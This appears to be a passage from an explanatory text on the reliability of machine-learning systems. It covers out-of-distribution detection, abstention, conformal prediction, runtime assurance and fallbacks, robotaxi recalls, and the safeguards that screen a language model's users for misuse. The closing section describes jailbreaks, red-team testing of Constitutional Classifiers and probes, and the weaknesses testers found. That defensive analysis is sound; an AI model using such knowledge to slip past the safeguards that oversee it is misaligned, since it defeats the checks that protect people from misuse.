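Theory offers one reason for these difficulties. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend a 2022 result about when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Under the standard definition they use, an algorithm learns if its error approaches the lowest achievable error as it receives more training data. They derive a condition that any learnable case must meet and prove that several kinds of case fail it.

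The problem arises because the training data contain only familiar inputs. A detector might, for example, register only whether a document is printed, handwritten or more than ten pages long. In training, 90 per cent of invoices are printed and 10 per cent handwritten. If the unfamiliar documents turn out to be handwritten delivery notes, the detector may do best by flagging everything handwritten. If they turn out to be long contracts, it should accept handwritten documents and flag only long ones. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which detector to build.

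Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They separate uniform learning, in which one amount of training data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learning, in which the amount may depend on the case. Under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, several of the negative results become positive. These results are less useful to a company that has to decide whether the data it already has are enough, because the amount needed may depend on the case.

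### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. A distance score measures whether the input's features are far from those in training, and a score based on logits measures whether the model is unsure which of its labels applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, and Li and colleagues show cases where the answers to these questions differ.

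In one experiment, a model trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 53.7 per cent. No formula applied to those features could have done much better, because they lacked the information needed to separate dogs from cats.

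Sometimes a model's features contain the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input, but the detector fails to use it. In one study, keeping only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required access to the unfamiliar images, and the features that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

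Scores based on logits fail in a different way. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is rightly unsure which label to give, even though the photographs are familiar. The scores barely distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of around 60. The model was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about its training categories.

Li and colleagues also consider the usual remedies:

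- **Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.** Teaching a model to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images, which the model ought to have handled.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
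- **Using larger models.** These do better, but even the largest one tested lacked some of the features it needed to separate nearly similar images.
- **Estimating how probable the input is.** Suppose familiar values cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2. An accurate model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, so it flags both, although an unfamiliar value would hardly ever be −2.

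*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) attributes some of the poor results to faulty tests. It found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data, so detectors lost marks for correctly treating that class as familiar. Removing the error raised the AUROC from 32.6 to 91.1 per cent. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since correcting a benchmark doesn't help a model that can't tell a cat from a dog.

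The objection is strongest against a detector meant to catch anything unfamiliar, and weaker where the operator knows roughly what will arrive. The invoice company can collect a few hundred reminders, credit notes and delivery notes and train the model to recognise them. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work when the examples represent what will arrive later, but they consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which encounter something different each time.

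In practice, an accounts department cares more about whether the model has read an invoice correctly than about whether the invoice comes from a different distribution. A score that reflects doubt about the answer is at least relevant to that concern.

### Letting the model abstain

Abstention means the model gives no answer when its confidence is too low, and the case goes elsewhere, usually to a person. Suppose the model misreads 400 of the month's 10,000 invoices. The company ranks the invoices by confidence and refers the least certain 1,000 to clerks. If 265 of the errors are among them, 135 remain in the other 9,000.

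| | Invoices | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% |
| Referred to clerks | 1,000 | 265 | 26.5% |
| Processed automatically | 9,000 | 135 | 1.5% |

Using the confidence score to choose 1,000 invoices for referral catches 265 errors, assuming the clerks notice every error in them. Referring 1,000 at random would have caught only about 40, so the score is useful even though nearly three quarters of the referred invoices were fine. At six minutes each, the clerks spend 100 hours on them. Referring another 1,000 would take another 100 hours and could catch at most 135 more errors.

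The company can decide where to stop reviewing by comparing costs. If a review costs €3 and a misread invoice costs €60 to correct, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5 per cent.

Abstention handles difficult cases of a familiar kind well but can miss new kinds altogether, because it depends on the errors being concentrated among the invoices the model is uncertain about. If a billing firm introduces a layout that makes the model confidently misread another 200 invoices, none of them will reach a clerk, and the errors in automatic payments will rise from 135 to 335.

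### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of possible answers with a guarantee attached. The company first sets aside some past invoices whose correct totals it knows, say 999 of them, that the model did not train on. For each one, it computes a score that is high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct answer

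It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For n invoices and an acceptable miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 999 invoices and α = 5 per cent, it is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. For each new invoice, the system keeps every candidate total that scores 0.7 or less, which means the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3.

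If the model assigns a new invoice's total a probability of 0.62 of being €1,250, 0.34 of being €1,520 and 0.04 of being €125, the set contains the first two totals, and a clerk has to choose between them. If it gives one total a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that total and the payment can go ahead.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 95 per cent of the time, however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets. This is because, if the new invoice comes from the same process as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it is no higher than the 950th is at least 95 per cent. The guarantee requires what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new invoices together does not change the probabilities.

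The guarantee covers the average over all invoices, not the ones the company pays automatically. If 8,000 of the 10,000 sets contain a single answer and all 500 permitted misses are among them, 6.25 per cent of the automatic payments will be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover each kind of invoice separately. The sets might contain the correct total for 96 per cent of printed invoices but only 76 per cent of handwritten ones, which still averages 95 per cent if one invoice in twenty is handwritten.

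When the builders arrive and handwritten invoices rise to 30 per cent, the average falls to 90 per cent, and the procedure gives no warning that the guarantee no longer holds. The company can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for handwritten invoices, or by giving handwritten examples more weight when it computes a single cut-off for all invoices. Neither fix works for a new kind of document, because the company has no past examples of it to use in setting the cut-off. If the document is a payment reminder, the set can't contain the right answer, because every candidate in it is a payment. An adversary breaks the condition deliberately, by choosing invoices unlike those used for calibration.

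### Questions a language model cannot answer

If a clerk asks a language model what discount the company agreed with a supplier, and the contract mentions none, the model should reply that it can't find one, but it may produce a plausible figure instead. Other questions contain a false assumption, or are ambiguous because two contracts are in force.

The scores above are harder to interpret in such cases. A language model assigns probabilities to words, so it divides the probability of a single answer between phrasings such as "3 per cent", "three per cent" and "a 3% discount". A low probability may therefore reflect doubt about the wording rather than about the answer. One way around this is to ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. Disagreement is a useful warning, but a model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it every time.

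Researchers know less about detecting unfamiliar text than unfamiliar images. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes methods designed for natural language as "still underexplored" and treats the detection of hallucinations, or false statements that a model makes up, as a related field. In their one test with text, Li and colleagues used BART, a small language model from before the chatbot era, which could judge with 96.3 per cent accuracy whether one sentence followed from another. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar examples also accepted more than 95 per cent of one unfamiliar set and 92 per cent of another, so the scores were almost useless for detecting unfamiliar examples. However, the first set poses the same kind of question as the training data, so BART may have answered many of those examples correctly. The result is also weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

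How developers grade models also affects whether they abstain. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only when p exceeds 75 per cent. A company can use the same scoring when it chooses a model for its clerks, with a penalty that reflects the harm a wrong answer would do.

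### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled its robotaxis in 2026 over flooded roads and freeway construction zones. The recall documents describe different faults in the two cases, though both can look like failures to recognise unusual conditions.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A better detection score would not have helped much, because the car had at least detected the possible hazard but failed to respond properly. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

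NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in construction zones in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, these cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Designers of self-driving cars know about road works, so the system probably failed to recognise a particular arrangement of signs and cones.

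Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition and corrected the priorities. It also made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, instead of waiting for a certain detection.

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came after a 6 November software update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The new recall filing, which Wilkins quotes, attributes the problem to the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and KQED's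 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the state's motor vehicle department on the danger to construction workers. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

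Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with the recalls, because a system can be very good at ordinary driving and poor in rare situations that barely affect the average. In June, Koopman had already criticised the company in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* for continuing to drive after quick fixes failed, first for stopped school buses and flooded roads and then for construction zones. Koopman doubted that any company could track all the hazards on real roads well enough to steer its cars around them. The incident on 9 November, when three cars drove into a coned-off lane three days after the latest fix, supports that view.

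## Switching to a safe fallback

A system that detects a problem, as the Waymo car did at the flooded road, needs a safe response. One option is a fallback, a simpler or more restricted way of operating when the main model is unreliable. Control engineers, who develop the software that steers aircraft and robots, have worked out a design, called Simplex or runtime assurance, for deciding when to switch to a fallback.

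### The Simplex design

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, often because it contains a neural network. The trusted controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the trusted controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do the main controller's job. For example, a car's main controller might take passengers across a city while its trusted controller can only brake.

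The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action could take the system by the next check.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable ones, from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 3 metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything. It is not in a recoverable state, because its brakes can't stop it in time. The switching condition is therefore:

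Switch if the proposed action could take the system out of the recoverable states before the next check.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, every action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, and the trusted controller keeps the system within those states. The system therefore stays safe however badly the main controller behaves. But the proof holds only if the monitor's measurements and predictions are right. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the trusted controller and the monitor must also run correctly, because the original design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all three share one computer, a crash disables the fallback along with the main controller.

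### How early to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its brakes respond half a second after the monitor decides to switch. The distance it needs is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The delay adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres and the braking takes 100 / 10 = 10 metres, so the switch must come at least 15 metres before the obstacle.

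Now suppose that the speedometer shows 10 m/s but is wrong. The monitor still switches at 15 metres, with these results:

| Actual speed | Distance needed | Result of switching at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s | 12.6 m | Stops 2.4 m short |
| 10 m/s | 15.0 m | Stops at the obstacle |
| 11 m/s | 17.6 m | Hits it at 5.1 m/s |
| 12 m/s | 20.4 m | Hits it at 7.3 m/s |

A 10 per cent error in speed raises the distance needed by 17 per cent, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the true speed can be up to 11 m/s when the instrument shows 10, the monitor has to switch at 17.6 metres. If it checks only every tenth of a second, it must add the 1.1 metres the car can travel between checks. A wet road that halves the braking would add far more distance than either of these.

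A monitor that switched at 50 metres would cover all these errors, but the car would brake for every van parked ahead. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same problem in more complicated machines. Quick checks tend to be over-cautious when engineers can describe only a small part of the recoverable region, while more exact calculations may take too much computing time. A well-placed switch may also protect the vehicle but prevent it from completing its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also checks whether the car can still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget after a command.

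### Replacing one action at a time

Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions for systems that learn by trial and error. The shield can be placed before the learning system, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces the system's chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

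Suppose the car is 17 metres from the obstacle, its brakes now respond at once, and it chooses an action every half second. If it keeps its speed, it will be 12 metres away at the next choice and need 10 metres to stop, so the shield allows this. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it will be 11.75 metres away and need 12.1 metres to stop, so the shield blocks this. The main controller still makes all other decisions, including whether to steer around the obstacle.

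A shield needs a model of how its surroundings behave. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple simulated world in which an opponent tries to catch the learning system. The shield is computed for the opponent's worst possible behaviour, so the learner doesn't have to get caught to learn how to escape. Assuming the worst is right for an adversary, but in ordinary traffic it would rule out overtaking, since any driver might swerve. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that errors in the shield can also block good actions. If the shield finds no safe action, the system needs a default, so it again needs a trusted controller.

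*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network to represent a machine's safe region when the machine is too complicated for engineers to work out the region by hand, and then verifies the network. The verification approximates how the machine moves under its backup controller, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

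### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), published by the standards organisation ASTM in 2021, adapts runtime assurance to drones. It is meant for functions that developers can't certify by traditional methods, such as a machine-learning autopilot. The designer surrounds the unproven function with an input manager that validates data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions, all built to a proven standard.

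The unproven function can also be a person, such as the pilot in ASTM's main example, a system for avoiding collisions with the ground. The pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, the system takes control and flies a recovery manoeuvre. On the US Air Force's F-16s, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

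ASTM uses two limits. Crossing the outer one means the whole system has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers a recovery function, and the designer must leave enough room between the two for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For the car, the outer limit is the obstacle, and the inner one is the distance, 15 metres or more, at which the car switches.

The standard also defines where the protection applies:

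coverage = conditions where a monitor works ∩ conditions where a recovery function works

If the monitor works day and night but the recovery function works only by day, the system is covered only by day, and ASTM forbids using it at night. ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main function.

### A flight test

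*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a related system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A human pilot stood in for the unreliable controller and tried to break the limits. The team completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024.

Their software blends two commands instead of switching abruptly. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. The command it sends is:

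command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

β is a positive number that sets how late and how sharply the software intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden area while the software held the aircraft parallel to the area's edge.

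The team reports success on every test point, but the load on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than in the software's model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The software also began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor. A sharper blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control.

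A deliberate attack on the limits is a harder test than random errors. But a system that failed one test in ten would pass 14 in a row about 23 per cent of the time, so the flights are weak evidence about rare failures. Most of the assurance comes from the mathematics, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The flights are good evidence that this simplification was close enough in the conditions tested. Singletary also runs a company that sells such technology.

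### Fallbacks in software

In the invoice system, a payment order is difficult to recover once it has gone to the bank. If the company sends its orders at 16:00 and needs half an hour to withdraw them, the monitor has to switch to the fallback by 15:30.

The company could choose among several fallbacks:

| Fallback | What still happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based substitute | Fixed rules pay electronic invoices that exactly match a purchase order | All other invoices wait |
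| Smaller model | It reads every invoice, with more errors | It may make the same mistakes as the main model |
| Read-only operation | The main model drafts payments but can't send them | Clerks must approve or correct every draft |
| Refusal | Clerks process invoices by hand | Work piles up |

The rule-based substitute is closest to a trusted controller, because programmers can test its few rules thoroughly. A smaller model may be cheaper to run and faster, but nobody has proved it safe either. If it was trained on the same invoices as the main model, a new layout may cause errors in both. Going back to the last good version, as Cloudflare does with its data files, has the same weakness if the invoices have changed rather than the software.

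Refusal is safe only for a limited time. The company receives about 500 invoices each working day, and four clerks who spend six minutes on each can process 320, so the backlog grows by 180 a day. If every invoice is due within ten working days of arrival, new ones will start to miss their deadline after about 18 working days. The company has that long to repair the model, hire more clerks or add the rule-based substitute.

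A system can also have several levels of fallback. Before its 2023 accident, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, defined five "degraded states" for its cars, which it later included in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. If a safety system had a tolerable fault, the car drove back to base under stricter limits. For a more serious fault it pulled over, and for a still more serious one it slowed to a stop away from junctions. If it lost its main driving system completely, it stopped in its lane.

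If a fallback skips checks, attackers gain by triggering it, just as they do with a layer that fails open. Manual processing therefore needs the same checks on bank accounts as normal operation.

### Returning to normal

If a system returns to its main controller as soon as the danger passes, it may have to switch away again moments later. Engineers call this chattering. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to spend a minimum dwell time under the trusted controller before switching back.

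A second remedy is to use different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. The company's model normally misreads 4 per cent of invoices. The company could switch to the fallback when errors exceed 8 per cent and return to the model only when they fall below 5 per cent. With a single threshold of 8 per cent, an error rate that wavered between 7.5 and 8.5 per cent could cause a switch every few days.

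But while the fallback is running, the main model makes no payments, so nobody sees its errors. The company can let the model keep reading invoices without acting on them, and compare its answers with those from the rules or the clerks. Suppose the company requires fewer than 25 errors in 500 invoices. A model that still misread 8 per cent of invoices would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, while one that was back to misreading 4 per cent would pass about 85 per cent of the time. Once the model passes, the company can send it a small share of invoices first, as in a staged rollout.

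Sometimes the system should not switch back to its main function automatically. ASTM allows for cases where the recovery function stays in control because the main function is still misbehaving, or because reactivating it is undesirable. Suspected fraud is a good reason to wait for a person to decide, since attackers can behave well for a few days.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began pulling over out of traffic, a fallback manoeuvre, and dragged her about 20 feet. The times below come from Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise commissioned and published.

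| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands about 6.5 metres in front of the car, the last moment at which braking could have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
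| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The software could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by pulling over. It pulled over because it misclassified a frontal collision as a less severe one from the side. Just before impact, the laser sensors that helped to locate the collision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly.

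Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the fallback ran as designed. It failed because the choice of manoeuvre relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. In Simplex terms, pulling over was not a safe action from the car's actual state. The wheel-slip check used a different observation and stopped the car, although it didn't detect a trapped person either. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

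Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving, but it moved a twentieth of a second after stopping. He suspects that Cruise was under pressure to clear the road quickly because its stranded cars had blocked traffic before. Such pressure would have had some basis, since a stationary car can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. But pulling over with a person under the car made her injuries much worse, which is a far greater harm than blocking a lane for a while after a minor side collision. When the software can't determine which situation it is in, it should use the fallback whose worst outcome is less bad.

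Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven only a little over five million miles in total, too few to confirm this estimate. The company said its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

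### When no state is safe

The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the term means only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be small. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the VISTA's backup manoeuvre was a turn.

Stopping may also be safe only briefly, or only in some places. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, a Waymo car became stranded on the tracks in November 2026 with the crossing gates down, and reversed through a barrier to get clear. Staying on the tracks would have been the wrong fallback, whatever made the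 car stop there.

Designers have to ask whether a fallback is safe in the particular state where the system will use it, and for how long. Sometimes the system can keep a safe state within reach only by acting earlier. For example, a self-driving car whose fallback is to stop should not drive onto railway tracks until there is room on the other side.

### Tasks with no trusted substitute

A company might ask a language model to research which of its suppliers may go bankrupt. No simple, verified program can take over and write that report. The fallback could be to produce no report, which avoids false claims but leaves the company without the warning it wanted. The company also has no formula for when to switch, because there is no measure, comparable to braking distance, of how close a paragraph is to a damaging falsehood.

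*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial solution when no backup controller has been proven safe. It replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

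That works because a computer can check whether two flight paths will bring aircraft too close together. In the supplier report, software can check that the figures match the published accounts and that the sums are right, but it can't check in the same way whether a supplier with heavy debts will survive the year. For that prediction, the company can keep mistakes recoverable by limiting what the report can trigger. For example, the report could prompt a phone call to the supplier but not cancel an order.

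## Screening a language model's users for misuse

A wrong report about a supplier does harm because people act on something false. A language model can also do harm with a correct answer, if the person asking wants to make a poison or break into a bank. The user is then the adversary, and the provider has to find a few such people among millions whose questions often look much the same. (An honest user may also pass on instructions that somebody else has hidden in a document, but that problem needs different defences.)

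### One request through the layers

If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the first obstacle is the model itself. Anthropic trains its Claude models to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to distinguish discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to do harm. Unlike a filter that only allows or blocks, a trained model can answer part of a question, for example by explaining how doctors treat nerve agent poisoning. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which reduces the dangerous information the model can provide. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the research organisation GovAI, lists this filtering among five current practices.

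A safeguard classifier is a model that labels requests or responses as acceptable or not. An input classifier reads the request and can stop the exchange before the chatbot starts to answer. Because it is a separate model that isn't meant to be helpful, it may block a request that the chatbot would have gone along with. But it can't see the reply, and a question about the chemistry of pesticides could lead to either a general explanation or instructions for making one.

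An exchange classifier reads the request together with the response as the chatbot generates it, so it can cut off a reply partway through. It can also recognise harm that is apparent only from the two together, which separate checks on the request and the response may both miss.

A probe uses the internal numbers that a model computes to produce each word. These may indicate that a request is harmful even when the text looks innocent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find these numbers much harder to manipulate than the model's final output.

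All these checks examine one conversation at a time. Somebody planning an attack could ask 50 questions over three weeks, each of which a chemistry student might have asked. Only a review of the account's history can connect the questions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, and says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

The provider can then restrict or ban the account. A ban hinders a user more than a refusal does, because the user has to obtain a new account rather than just rephrase the question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for identifying dissidents. In some cases the company also passed information to the authorities, who can arrest and prosecute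 criminals.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published by researchers at Anthropic in early 2025, describes a pair of safeguard classifiers, one for requests and one for responses. The researchers generated artificial training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. To cover a new threat, the researchers could change the rules and generate more examples without waiting for real attacks.

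Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is mainly about defending against universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a question its safeguards should stop, and a universal one works on most such questions in a given field. The announcement reports that a prototype defence withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused far too many harmless requests. An updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while increasing computing by 23.7 per cent and refusing an extra 0.38 per cent of requests. In a public contest, testers found one universal jailbreak.

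Later tests found weaknesses caused by judging requests and responses separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced the two separate checks with one exchange classifier, which judges the request and response together. Testers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, but screening took 50 per cent more computation.

### Cascades

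A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap check on all traffic and an expensive one only on the cases that the cheap check flags. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 per cent as much as serving the model's reply, the expensive one costs 50 per cent, and the cheap check sends 5 per cent of traffic onwards:

total = 1% + 5% × 50% = 3.5%

Running the expensive check on everything would cost 50 per cent.

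The cheap check can raise many false alarms without much harm, because a flag only leads to a second check, which the user doesn't notice. Its misses are more serious, because a harmful exchange that it passes never reaches the expensive check. Designers therefore set the cheap check's threshold low. If it flags 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and the expensive check catches 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent. If a lower threshold made it flag 99 per cent of harmful exchanges and send 10 per cent of all traffic to the expensive check, the cascade would catch 89.1 per cent and cost 6 per cent.

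In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a language model screened all traffic and sent about 10 per cent of it to a second model about three times its size. The smaller model accounted for 77 per cent of the total computation, so further savings had to come from reducing the computation it used.

### Probes

A probe can be cheap because the model has already done most of the work. At each token (a word or part of a word), the layers of the network produce a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

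z = w · a + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge a reply before it is finished, and one odd word can produce a very high score. The researchers therefore averaged the score, z, over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10, the average is about −3.1, which corresponds to a 4 per cent probability of harm. The high-scoring token alone would have given over 99.9 per cent.

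The training labels were another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving that opening a 50 per cent probability of harm. The researchers gave more weight to errors at the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could treat the opening as harmless with little penalty.

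On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests, the probe did almost as well as a small separate classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they made different errors. In the final system, the probe checks everything. For the exchanges it escalates, the score is:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

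The classifier can therefore overrule a mildly suspicious probe but not easily a very suspicious one.

### How much the successor improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of normal traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 1) |
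|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 1.5 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 8.8 | 0.036% | 0.28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 0.035 |

The final design adds about 1 per cent to the cost of serving the model. In a trial in December 2025, it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without refusing anyone. It sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage and would have refused one in 2,000.

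Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from the original 0.38 per cent to this 0.05 per cent. But in the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from a change in settings or traffic, and the new design's clear advantage is its lower cost.

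The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. If that design had been as easy to break as the first, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. They found no universal jailbreak, but they hadn't found one for the two-classifier cascade either. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find one for the cascade, after much effort and with automated tools.

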